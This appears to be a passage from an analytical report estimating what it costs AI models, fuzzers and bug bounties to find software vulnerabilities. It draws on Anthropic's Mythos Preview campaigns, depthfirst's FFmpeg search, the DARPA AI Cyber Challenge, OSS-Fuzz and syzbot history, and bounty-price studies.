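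The exploit row went out of date within weeks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice, in a test environment without the *sandbox*, the barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Anthropic concluded that finding flaws cost about a tenth as much as exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits. Even if the second experiment cost ten times as much as the first, model fees would be about 221 dollars per exploit, down from 2,000. The 181 include repeated successes on the same flaws, and the exploits ran in a bare JavaScript engine rather than a complete browser. But 500 dollars for an exploit against a poorly defended program, such as the dentists' booking system, no longer seems far-fetched.

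### One good run in a thousand

In the campaign that found the OpenBSD flaw, Carlini and colleagues first had the model rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. They then started a separate copy of the model on each file, beginning with the highest-rated, and asked it to find a vulnerability. Each copy could run the program to test suspected bugs. A final copy filtered out the trivial reports.

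A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under 20,000 dollars in total. The most serious result was a mistake in how the system handles network acknowledgements, which would let anyone on the network crash a machine remotely. The runs also produced "several dozen more findings". If that means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most 417 to 833 dollars on average.

The particular run that found the crash cost under 50 dollars. That is the price of a search by someone who already knows which of the thousand runs will succeed, and nobody does. If each run has a small chance *s* of finding the flaw and costs *k* dollars, a searcher should expect to spend *k* / *s* before finding it. With one success in 1,000 runs at 20 dollars each, the best estimate is 20,000 dollars. It is a very loose estimate, since a single success in a thousand attempts is statistically compatible with anything from about 3,600 to 790,000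 dollars. (The calculation treats the runs as alike, although each looked at a different file.)

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. The "$20,000 bug" figure is too high, because it assigns the cost of the whole campaign to one flaw and none to the several dozen others. It would be the right price only for a buyer who wanted a flaw at least as serious as the OpenBSD crash and had no use for anything less.

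The range of 417 to 833 dollars has a problem too, since it is a price per finding and nobody has published how many of the findings OpenBSD's developers accepted. The acceptance rate makes a large difference:

- Outside security firms judged 94 per cent of the Claude findings they reviewed to be valid. At that rate the range becomes 442 to 885 dollars.
- If maintainers accepted them at the Firefox rate, 22 in 112, it becomes 2,121 to 4,242 dollars.
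- At the one-in-nine rate of curl's November batch, it becomes 3,750 to 7,500 dollars.

These figures all leave out the cost of people's time. The 94 per cent is also generous, because it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

### Two searches of FFmpeg

FFmpeg is a free library that many services use to read and convert video. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview over it several hundred times for roughly 10,000 dollars. They found a 16-year-old flaw, which they thought would be hard to exploit, and several others that they considered important. They don't say how many flaws they found in total, so the cost per vulnerability can't be calculated.

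The security company depthfirst later searched FFmpeg with its own AI agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that the agent had scanned about 1.5 million lines of code and found 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities, each with an input that reproduces the problem. The company put the cost at around 1,000 dollars, or 48 dollars per flaw, and its *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* compares that total with Anthropic's 10,000 dollars.

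The comparison is weaker evidence about efficiency than it seems. Anthropic's spending found an unstated number of flaws and depthfirst's found 21, so their costs per flaw can't be compared. The flaws may also differ in severity. The figure of 48 dollars per flaw depends on what counts as confirmed. If FFmpeg's maintainers judged the 21 as Mozilla judged Anthropic's reports, about four would be vulnerabilities, at some 240 dollars each. Even that would be very cheap. But a company selling an AI search tool has a strong incentive to publish its best run, and the 1,000 dollars excludes the work that led up to the run.

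The order of the two searches may matter more than their prices. According to depthfirst, Google and Anthropic had already analysed FFmpeg intensively, and fuzzers had been working on it for years. If findable flaws were scarce, a cheap third search should have found almost nothing. It found 21, which suggests that FFmpeg still has a high density of flaws or that different tools find different ones. In either case, a defender who has run one good search cannot assume that an attacker using another tool will find nothing.

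### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Most of these prices come from the company that ran the search, but the AI Cyber Challenge provides a more independent record. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this competition from 2023 to 2025 to encourage systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, according to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenges built from real open-source projects, including curl. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, most written by hand and modelled on past vulnerabilities.

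DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws the organisers had not planted. DARPA puts the average cost at about 152 dollars per competition task and notes that bug bounties range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The 152 dollars is the average cost of one success, a smaller unit than finding and patching a flaw. The slides that Carney, the programme's manager, showed at the final (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*) define a success as any one of four things: an input that triggers a flaw, a patch, a correct verdict on somebody else's report, or a bundle linking these together. A team that found a flaw, patched it and bundled the two would have had three successes from one flaw, for 456 dollars on average.

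Carney also reports total spending of $359,000, of which $82,000 went on models. The teams found 72 different flaws, planted and real, at an average cost of about $5,000 each. This overstates the cost for a single searcher, because seven teams were looking for the same flaws and often found them separately.

The scores give a better estimate. An input that triggered a flaw earned between one and two points, depending on how quickly the team submitted it. The teams' discovery points on Carney's scoreboard add up to about 365, so they must have submitted between 183 and 365 successful inputs. Dividing all the money by those counts gives roughly 1,000 to 2,000 dollars each time a team found a flaw, including the cost of patching. That is cheap for early 2025 technology, but about ten times the figure DARPA chose for its announcement.

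The contest kept costs down partly by supplying fuzzing harnesses for every scored challenge. These are small programs that feed inputs to a piece of code, and a searcher would otherwise have to write them. Many of the planted flaws were also easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no AI, on only the harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, and found 34 of the 63 in 8,906 processor-hours. At an assumed five cents per processor-hour, that is 445 dollars, or 13 dollars per flaw. The teams' systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java programs, and these are a better measure of what AI added.

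Checking cost the teams nothing, because the organisers' scoring system did it automatically. A team whose submissions were wrong half the time lost only about 6 per cent of its points. Theori, the company whose tool would later find Copy Fail, won a prize for spending the least per patched flaw, though only 44 per cent of its submissions were correct. Its system might not have been the cheapest if a maintainer had needed to read every submission.

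Zhang and colleagues tested two AI patching agents on the same 63 flaws, and the model fees were 120 dollars for one and 222 for the other. Checking by hand whether the patches were correct then took them two person-weeks. At the wages Pesoli and colleagues assume, those 80 hours would cost between 8,000 and 20,000 dollars, at least 23 times the combined model fees.

### Finding a known flaw again

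Companies often support claims about AI searching with scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The best known is CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce vulnerabilities that people have already found. Scores have risen quickly. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview reached 83.1 per cent in April 2026, compared with 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6. In late 2025, Anthropic had described an older model, Opus 4.5, as close to solving all of CyberGym's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with its successor's score. In DARPA's contest, the share of planted flaws that the teams found rose from 37 per cent in the semifinal of August 2024 to 86 per cent a year later, although the two rounds used different flaws.

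A benchmark score does not convert into a price for new flaws. CyberGym also looked for new flaws in 759 crashes that AI agents had caused and found nine zero-days, or about one for every 84 crashes. This ratio is not a false-alarm rate, because many crashes can have the same cause, but someone still has to sort them.

Scores can also understate progress. Mythos Preview scored only 16.5 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym. In a separate Anthropic test, each model gets one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 never took full control of any.

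Finding a known flaw again is cheaper than a blind search, partly because the searcher knows the flaw exists. A failed attempt is then a reason to try again, whereas in a blind search it may mean there is nothing to find. Somebody has usually chosen the right file, and sometimes the kind of mistake to look for. The searcher can also check the result against a known answer in minutes. Pesoli and colleagues add that when engineers design tools around a known type of flaw, they build part of the discovery into them.

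David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, measured the cost of this easier task. They took six flaws that Anthropic's announcements link to Mythos, including the OpenBSD crash, and gave three other models the file containing each flaw, without saying what was wrong with it. Each model tried each flaw three times, for a total of 54 attempts.

| Model | Attempts that found the flaw | Model fees | Fees per success |
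|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 18 | $60.87 | $12 |
| Claude Opus | 1 of 18 | $88.08 | $88 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 18 | $3.50 | none |

When GPT-5.5 was given the right file, it cost about 12 dollars on average to find a serious vulnerability, at 3.38 dollars per attempt and a success rate of 28 per cent. If nobody knew which of 1,000 files held the flaw, one pass over all of them would cost 3,380 dollars. At the same success rate, finding the flaw would take 3.6 passes on average, or about 12,000 dollars. A real search would cost less per flaw, because ranking the files shortens the list and other flaws turn up along the way.

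The models submitted 53 candidates in total. Six were correct, and in one other case GPT-5.5 found a different flaw from the set. The rest were plausible suspicions about something else in the file. David and Gervais could check every candidate against the known answer, but in a blind search someone would have to investigate all 53. At half an hour to two hours each, that would cost between 2,650 and 26,500 dollars, compared with 152 dollars in model fees.

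These results probably understate what models could do in late 2026. David and Gervais gave each attempt 15 minutes and tools that could only read the code, while Anthropic let Mythos Preview run the software and test suspected flaws. The model that David and Gervais list as "Claude Opus 4.7" also has the identifier of a model from May 2025, so its results may come from a much older model.

### What the published prices leave out

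Building the system that directs the model takes engineers' time, which the prices for OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the DARPA final do not include. In DARPA's case, this leaves out two years of work by seven teams. In August, APNIC (2026), the organisation that manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, published an account by a security researcher who thinks this system matters more than the model. The researcher used a purpose-built workflow to find zero-days with Opus 4.6, the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. If the researcher is right, much of the cost of searching is the one-off cost of building the workflow, and each later search is cheap. The researcher has also released the framework as open source, so other people can avoid part of the one-off cost.

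People rarely announce searches that find little. Anthropic scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times with Mythos Preview and found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but the model could not turn any of them into a working remote attack. It did build attacks that require an existing account on the machine. At the OpenBSD rate, 3,000 scans would have cost up to $60,000 without producing a working remote attack.

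Duplicates also cost money. In November Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws after finding that many duplicated its other findings. Someone had already written up each duplicate and sent it to a maintainer.

The lowest cost figures also apply to the kind of flaw that is easiest to check. Most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues describe are *memory errors*, in which a program reads or writes outside the space it has set aside. A standard tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program when that happens, so a machine can confirm the fault without a person. A *logic flaw*, such as a login page that lets in someone with no password, usually does not cause a crash, and a checker has to know what the program was supposed to do. Mythos Preview finds logic flaws too, but Carlini and colleagues say they have no near-perfect check for those. *V* is larger and *p* is harder to know for logic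 flaws, and both raise the cost per confirmed vulnerability.

Anthropic pays outside firms to review its most serious findings before it reports them, even when they are memory errors. In a sample of 198 reports, the reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model 89 per cent of the time, so a cheaper review might be safe for some flaws. Anthropic says human review currently limits how fast it can report.

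The recipient's work, *T*, is the hardest part to price because few volunteers record their hours, though a company can record its employees'. Pesoli and colleagues want everyone who publishes a search campaign to report the hours maintainers spent on it and the number of accepted fixes per hour. Anthropic's and Mozilla's accounts of the first Firefox search give neither figure.

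## Fuzzing as an earlier fall in the cost of discovery

About a decade before AI models could search code for vulnerabilities, better fuzzers made some kinds of flaw cheap to find. There are now years of records on what those fuzzers found, how quickly people fixed it and who paid, while AI search is too new to have a record that long.

Fuzzing dates from 1990, but simple fuzzers feed programs random data, which most reject at the first check. In 2013 Michał Zalewski, a security researcher at Google, released American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free tool that popularised *coverage-guided* fuzzing. Google engineers built a similar tool, libFuzzer.

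Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes, and it checks the bytes one at a time. A random file has a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the program each input causes to run. When a random change gets the first byte right, the program reaches the second check for the first time, so the fuzzer saves that input and makes its next changes to copies of it. Guessing each byte takes about 256 tries on average, so all four take about a thousand. A real fuzzer needs more tries because it also changes the wrong bytes, but still far fewer than billions. Repeating this process takes the fuzzer deeper into the code, while AddressSanitizer catches memory errors. Nobody has to understand the program, which is part of what Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, call fuzzing's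 "low barrier to deployment".

### Ten thousand vulnerabilities, free of charge

Google first used these tools on its own browser, Chrome. In December 2016 it launched OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs them continuously on open-source projects for free. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) describes an early success with FreeType, a library that draws text on more than a billion devices. The service found a memory error a few hours after a developer introduced it, the maintainer fixed it, and the service confirmed the fix, all in one day.

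The table combines figures from Google's announcements over the years with an August 2023 figure that *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* quotes. That report is from Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

| Date | Projects | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | "Several" | 150 bugs found |
| May 2017 | 47 | Over 1,000 bugs found, 264 of them possible vulnerabilities |
| November 2018 | Not stated | Over 9,000 bugs reported |
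| January 2021 | 375 | Over 25,000 bugs found |
| February 2023 | 850 | Over 8,800 vulnerabilities and 28,000 bugs fixed |
| August 2023 | 1,000 | Over 10,000 vulnerabilities fixed |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | Over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs fixed |

The latest official totals are from May 2025 and come from the project's own page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. The number of projects is rounded. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) counted 1,288 projects that the service had fuzzed by January 2025 in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*.

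Google probably uses the word "vulnerabilities" more loosely here than it is used elsewhere. OSS-Fuzz labels each bug as security-related or not according to the kind of crash, and it gave the security label to 21 per cent of the bugs in one large sample. Vulnerabilities make up the same share of Google's May 2025 totals, if the two totals don't overlap. So the 13,000 are most likely real memory errors and similar faults that developers fixed, but not all of them have been shown to be exploitable.

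The service helped fix about 119 vulnerabilities a month up to February 2023 and about 156 a month from then to May 2025. New projects and better fuzzers presumably account for some of the rise.

### Who enrolled and what it took

Google accepted into OSS-Fuzz only open-source projects that had many users or were important to the world's computer systems. Early members included FFmpeg, the office suite LibreOffice and the database SQLite. OSS-Fuzz started with tools that suit C and C++, the languages in which memory errors are most common, and later added other languages such as Go, Java and Python. PHP, which runs many websites, is still not supported. Companies with closed-source products can run the underlying software themselves, but they have to pay for the machines. A program like the dentists' booking system would have been ineligible because it is closed-source and small.

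Eligible projects didn't always come forward, either. In 2018 Google was emailing critical projects to invite them to join, sometimes attaching a sample fuzzing harness to get them started (Ruhstaller and Chang, 2018, *A New Chapter for OSS-Fuzz*).

Joining was free but took work. Maintainers had to supply build instructions, write harnesses and then fix the bugs the service found. OSS-Fuzz would publish each bug after 90 days, fixed or not. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017), a progress report five months after launch, describes this as often a lot of work for people who maintain a project in their spare time. Google offered projects $1,000 for joining and up to $20,000 for doing the work thoroughly, which meant, among other things, writing harnesses that exercised more than 80 per cent of the code and updating them as the code changed.

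By February 2023 the programme had paid out just over $600,000, according to Google's *Taking the next step* (2023), which also raised the maximum reward to $30,000. Spread over the 850 projects then enrolled, that is about $700 each, or three to seven hours of an expert's time at the wages Pesoli and colleagues assume. The money went to some 65 contributors, so most projects presumably got nothing. Shirai and colleagues describe the participants as mostly high-profile projects that probably already tested and reviewed their code carefully. Projects with few maintainers, which had the most to gain from free fuzzing, were the least able to set it up.

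Google paid for the computing. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, say Google was using more than 25,000 machines across its own software and open-source projects. If each machine is one processor at five cents an hour, the price assumed earlier for the DARPA contest, a year of fuzzing costs about 11 million dollars.

### Finding old flaws faster and new ones at exponential cost

Böhme and Falk asked what an attacker or defender would gain by buying more machines. They ran AFL and libFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that each doubling of the number of machines adds about the same number of new flaws, but finding the same flaws in half the time takes only twice as many machines.

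Suppose a machine costs five cents an hour, one machine finds ten flaws in a program in a week, and each doubling of the number of machines adds three more.

| Machines running for a week | Total cost | Flaws found | Cost of each flaw added by the last doubling | Time to find the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 | 10 | – | 7 days |
| 2 | $17 | 13 | $3 | 3.5 days |
| 32 | $269 | 25 | $45 | 5 hours |
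| 1,024 | $8,602 | 40 | $1,434 | 10 minutes |

The first ten flaws cost less than a dollar each, and the last three cost $1,434 each.

This happens because some flaws are far easier to trigger than others. One might show up in every thousandth input and another in every trillionth. Doubling the number of inputs finds only the flaws that were slightly too rare to find before, and if rarity is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, each doubling finds a similar handful. Böhme and Falk point out that the pattern fails if all the flaws are equally hard to find, because a modest increase in machines would then find most of them. The earlier example of an attacker and a defender who both search until nothing is left made that assumption. If fuzzing is the better guide, a thousandfold fall in cost allows only about ten more doublings, and the flaws may never run out.

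A weakness of the experiments is that Böhme and Falk only simulated thousands of machines, by taking results from single machines and dividing all the times by the number of machines. The finding that 512 machines cut the average search from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute therefore follows from that division. The diminishing returns were measured, though also on the assumption that the machines share every discovery instantly. When Böhme and Falk ran 32 fuzzers side by side without sharing, the extra machines helped much less.

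**For a defender who searches first, this is good news.** Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding anything. Google then runs 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. At five cents an hour, that month costs about 91 million dollars. An attacker using the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, or about 9 billion dollars, to find five more. An attacker with only twice Google's machines would find about 0.75 flaws on average. (Böhme and Falk give a 15 per cent chance of finding one, but 15 per cent is the share of a hundredfold increase that one doubling covers, and it has to be multiplied by the five flaws.)

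The advantage depends on the attacker using the same fuzzer. A better one can make a one-in-a-trillion flaw easy to find, and several fuzzing experts who responded to the paper on Twitter said that improving the tool works better than buying machines. The advantage also depends on the defender fixing known flaws, since an attacker can easily find them again. Most of the flaws in a program that nobody has fuzzed take very little effort to find, so the projects that never joined OSS-Fuzz were the easiest targets for anyone with a copy of AFL.

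### How long the bugs lived

Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, collected 44,102 public OSS-Fuzz reports and traced as many as they could to the code changes that introduced and fixed each bug. The median bug lasted 324 days. Once OSS-Fuzz reported a bug, the median time to a fix was two days, and developers fixed 74.5 per cent within a week. An earlier study, Ding and Le Goues's *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021), put the median time to a fix at 5.3 days. It used OSS-Fuzz's records, which show a bug as fixed only when the service can no longer trigger it.

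Two days is fast, but that figure covers only bugs that people fixed. Keller and colleagues could match a repair to only about 10,000 of the reports. Shirai and colleagues collected a larger set of 72,660 reports, of which 77 per cent were marked "fixed". The rest were still open, could not be reproduced or had some other outcome.

Keller and colleagues also tested whether fuzzing uses up a program's flaws. In 94.6 per cent of projects, OSS-Fuzz found fewer bugs as time went on. But 47 per cent of the bugs they could trace were older than the project's enrolment. When they excluded those, only 51.9 per cent of projects showed a decline, about what chance would produce. So fuzzing removed old flaws while developers kept adding new ones at a roughly steady rate, as the long records of OpenBSD and Firefox also suggest.

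Shirai and colleagues saw the same pattern across 878 projects. The first fuzzing session found a bug in 36 per cent of them and the second in 20 per cent. By the 26th session the share was under 5 per cent, and it then settled around 2.19 per cent for thousands of sessions. With one session a day, an average project gets a new bug report on about eight days a year, which even a small team can manage once it has dealt with the first month.

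The flaws that fuzzers find may not be the ones that matter most to attackers. Of the OSS-Fuzz bugs in projects that also had published vulnerabilities (CVEs), only 9.2 per cent were of the same type as one of the project's CVEs. The comparison is ambiguous, because a project that uses fuzzing to fix its memory errors early will not have CVEs for them later. Still, the low share fits the common complaint that fuzzers miss mistakes in a program's logic.

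### The kernel's backlog

Google runs a similar service, syzbot, on the Linux kernel, where repairs have gone much less smoothly. Syzbot reports bugs whether or not the maintainers of that part of the kernel want them. As *SyzScope* (2021) describes, it publishes them on a public dashboard in real time, often with a small program that triggers the bug. OSS-Fuzz, by contrast, normally keeps a report private until some time after the fix, or for 90 days if no fix comes.

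A backlog of unfixed kernel bugs built up early. *Empirical Notes on the Interaction Between Continuous Kernel Fuzzing and Development* (Ruohonen and Rindell, 2019) counted more than 800 unresolved crashes in four kernels and found that BSD developers fixed theirs faster than Linux developers did. By early 2024, syzbot had reported over 5,570 Linux bugs and developers had patched 4,604, leaving almost a thousand, according to *SyzRetrospector* (Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian, 2024). By September 2026 developers had fixed 6,946, but *From Crash to Patch* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) still describes the backlog as growing.

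Bai and colleagues think the delay in fixing bugs matters as much as the number left unfixed. The median fix took 33 days when the mistake was in the same part of the code as the crash, and 55 days in the tenth or so of cases when it was somewhere else. In one example, the kernel crashed while reading the options for attaching a disk, but the error was in its security modules, two subsystems away. At least 4 per cent of the fixes repaired an earlier fix that was wrong or incomplete.

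More machines would not have found many of the bugs syzbot found any sooner. Bursey and colleagues estimate that syzbot took 405 days on average to find a bug, and that in a sample of 559 bugs, it could not reach the bug for an average of 331 days. One cause is that, as the kernel developer Tetsuo Handa pointed out in the mailing-list discussion *Policy regarding linux-next only changes* (2026), a minor bug in one module can stop syzbot from discovering a critical one elsewhere. Handa complained that interest in fixing the bugs syzbot finds was falling.

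Theodore Tso, who maintains one of the kernel's file systems, replied that not all bugs are worth fixing. Many of the reported bugs he sees require root privileges or a deliberately corrupted disk, so an attacker would gain little from them. Tso calls the backlog "a cost allocation problem." He argues that someone who asks a maintainer to fix a bug the maintainer's employer doesn't care about is passing the cost on, and that companies that want the bugs fixed should pay for it.

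Tso is surely right about many individual bugs, but someone has to investigate to know which ones are harmless. About a quarter of the reports that Bai and colleagues studied looked minor, such as a warning message or a hang. In 10.8 per cent of those, the fix changed code that protects the kernel's memory.

### Who gained first

Large software companies used fuzzers on their own products before they offered the service to anyone else. By the time of Böhme and Falk's paper, Google's fuzzing had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome, compared with 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. Microsoft's internal fuzzer found roughly a third of the bugs that file fuzzing turned up during the development of Windows 7, even though it usually ran after the other tools. Keller and colleagues cite an estimate that the fuzzer saved Microsoft millions of dollars in security updates.

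Those savings explain the order in which groups gained from fuzzing. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of fuzzing (machines, plus sorting and fixing bugs) with the cost of responding to the vulnerabilities it would have prevented. A company pays both, so fuzzing can be worth the money, but an unpaid maintainer sees little of the saving. OSS-Fuzz removed the cost of machines for maintainers, and projects with enough developers to sort and fix the bugs were the next to gain.

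AFL was free for attackers too. There is little public evidence of what they did with it, but that is weak reassurance because attackers don't announce their methods. Still, there are reasons to think they got less from it than defenders did. Pesoli and colleagues stress that turning an input that crashes a program into an exploit that works reliably on someone else's machine takes much more work, and a fuzzer provides only the crash. Private exploit developers also seem to have preferred reading code by hand, as the RAND data suggested.

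The clearest known case of attackers using a flaw that a fuzzer found is CVE-2019-2215, a memory error in a part of the Linux kernel that Android phones use. Syzbot reported it in late 2017. Kernel developers fixed it within months but didn't request a CVE number, and the fix never reached many phones, including Google's own Pixel 2. In October 2019 Project Zero, Google's team for researching unknown vulnerabilities, published the flaw and said it had evidence that attackers were using it. The attackers may have found it independently, but they could also have read syzbot's report, which had been public since 2017.

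### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI search has also begun by finding many old flaws. Some were in code that fuzzers had tested for years, which shows that coverage guidance can miss flaws even after long use. OSS-Fuzz began testing FFmpeg within five months of launching and had found 17 vulnerabilities in it by May 2017. But it missed the 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found, and depthfirst's cheap search later found 21 more.

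According to Carlini and colleagues, that flaw appears only when a single video frame contains 65,536 separate slices, because the program then treats a slice's number as the value it uses to mean "empty". A fuzzer favors files that reach new code. Going from 100 slices to 200 runs the same code again, so the fuzzer isn't guided to keep that file and try more slices. Anthropic says automated tools had run the faulty line five million times. A model that reads the code can identify that the two numbers might collide and work out what file would trigger the flaw.

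Fuzzers also miss code that their harnesses never reach. Shirai and colleagues describe an encryption library that kept growing while the number of lines its fuzzers ran stayed almost constant. AI helps by writing harnesses for the fuzzers. SC Media reported that Google's AI-written harnesses had found 26 new vulnerabilities by late 2024, including one in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Writing harnesses was a large part of the work maintainers had to do to enrol, so AI-written harnesses could bring in projects that stayed out.

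AI also finds a wider range of flaws than fuzzing does. Unit 42 says that its AI system found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months, and that only 8 per cent were memory errors, resource problems or other kinds that suit a fuzzer. Most of the rest were logic errors, such as failing to check whether a user has permission to do something. But only 39 of the projects were in C or C++, where fuzzers do best, so a different choice of projects would have given a different mix. Unit 42 also counted a flaw as confirmed when its own system reproduced it, whether or not the maintainers accepted it. At the Firefox rate of 22 in 112, about 2,800 would count as vulnerabilities. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against unpatched flaws.

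**Searching first seems to give defenders less of an advantage with AI than with fuzzing**, because that advantage depended on attackers using the same tool. Unit 42 ran several models on the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 flaws, 185 of which no other model found. The least productive found 139, of which 93 were unique to it. These results, like the two searches of FFmpeg, suggest that a search with one model leaves many flaws for an attacker using another. However, the projects had not been through years of repeated AI searching, and the overlap between models might grow once the easy flaws are gone, as happened with fuzzing.

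AI also does some of the work that fuzzing left to people. A fuzzer delivers a crash and an input that reproduces it. Unit 42's system also builds a demonstration, replays it in a clean environment, drafts a patch and writes the report. Tso similarly proposes using AI for the kernel to filter out unimportant syzbot reports, draft patches and produce programs that trigger a bug reliably. He already prefers Sashiko, an AI tool that reviews proposed kernel changes, to syzbot, because Sashiko reduces a maintainer's workload and leaves the extra work to whoever wants to add the code.

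It is uncertain whether this will clear a backlog like syzbot's. Bai and colleagues found that current AI repair tools are mostly prototypes that work on one bug at a time and depend on someone already knowing how to trigger the bug and roughly where the mistake is. In the kernel data, 45 per cent of the bugs that depend on the precise timing of parallel tasks lacked a program to trigger them, compared with 22 per cent of the others.

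## What bug bounties and exploit prices show

If flaws are getting cheaper to find, their prices should change. Software makers advertise bug bounties, while exploit brokers, who buy working attacks and resell them, advertise much larger sums. In spring 2026 Google cut some of its rewards for Chrome flaws to about a tenth of their previous size and raised its largest Android reward by half. By autumn, several bounty programmes had stopped paying. How to interpret these changes depends on what each buyer is paying for.

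### What the buyers pay for

Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* sets out Google's terms for paying people who report flaws in its browser. Google pays for the first report that lets its engineers reproduce a problem they didn't know about. It doesn't pay for later reports of the same flaw, for flaws that its own fuzzers find within 48 hours of the report, or for reports that come through a broker. Google is therefore paying for information that lets it fix a flaw before the flaw becomes widely known.

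A broker needs the flaw to stay unfixed. According to Pesoli and colleagues, the highest prices go to attacks that work remotely on current versions of the software, require no action from the victim, and are stealthy enough to keep working. Such an attack usually takes a chain of exploits, one to get in and others to get past each remaining barrier. The broker also pays for exclusivity, since an exploit loses most of its value once other people know the flaw.

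Bug bounties and exploit prices don't show what a flaw cost to find. An exploit that sells for $5 million may have cost its finder $100,000 or $4 million. Pesoli and colleagues argue that prices also depend on how useful the flaw is to the buyer, how scarce it is, the legal risks, and whether the buyer has a cheaper way to get the same result.

A bounty also doesn't measure how much safer the fix makes anyone. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, points out that a report's value depends partly on the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own staff did. That chance is close to Rescorla's *R*. Under its rules, Google pays as much for a flaw its engineers would have found the next month as for an equally severe one they would have missed for years.

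### What bounties bought before AI

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), the best-known early study, compared bounties with salaries. It found that over three years Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome flaws, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190 Firefox flaws, or roughly $3,000 each. Bounty reports accounted for 28 per cent of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24 per cent in Firefox's.

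Each programme therefore cost about $190,000 a year. The study's estimate for one developer was about $500 a day, according to the news site SecurityWeek, so each company spent roughly as much as one more security engineer would have cost. That engineer would have had to find 167 vulnerabilities a year to match the outside researchers in Chrome's programme.

The programs were a bargain partly because researchers put in unpaid time. Most people who received a reward received only one, and bounty hunting typically paid less than a full-time job. The totals also leave out what Google and Mozilla spent on checking worthless reports, a cost that has since grown a great deal.

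Later studies used data from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations. Sridhar and Ng (2021) found support for the claim that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined 35 programmes up to February 2016 and found that most received a burst of reports in their first weeks and then slowed. Twitter was an exception, with a nearly constant rate, and reports to the social network VKontakte peaked months after its launch. The typical rate falls in proportion to *t*<sup>−0.4</sup>, where *t* is the time since launch, so the rate in week 32 is a quarter of that in week one. Mingyi Zhao's earlier work on bounty platforms also found reports declining at many organisations, although those that paid more tended to receive more.

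An individual researcher's returns also shrink within a single programme. Maillart and colleagues estimated that the chance of finding a *k*-th flaw there falls as *k*<sup>−1.85</sup>, while the total reward for finding *k* flaws rises only as *k*<sup>1.40</sup>. The expected payoff, the product of the two, therefore falls as *k*<sup>−0.45</sup>, and by the tenth flaw it is about 35 per cent of what it was for the first. Across all programmes combined, the payoff rises slightly with each flaw, so researchers do best to find the flaws they are good at finding in one programme and then move to another. Existing programmes each received about one or two fewer reports for every new programme launched in a given month, which suggests that researchers do move on.

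A programme, however, benefits from having many researchers. Doubling their number slightly more than doubled the flaws found, which Maillart and colleagues explain by saying that each person brings different skills and habits. That may be less true now. If a thousand people point the same AI model at the same code, the thousandth adds much less than the thousandth person reading it without AI would have. Unit 42 found that different models mostly turn up different flaws, which suggests that some variety remains, but there are far fewer models than researchers.

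### What happened when Google paid more

In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the top rewards in its main bounty programme, raising the maximum from $31,337 to $101,010. It left rewards for the least important products unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The table gives the *elasticity*, the percentage rise in flaws reported divided by the percentage rise in the average reward.

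| Type of flaw | Flaws per month | Average reward | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.2 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 |
| In reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.3 |

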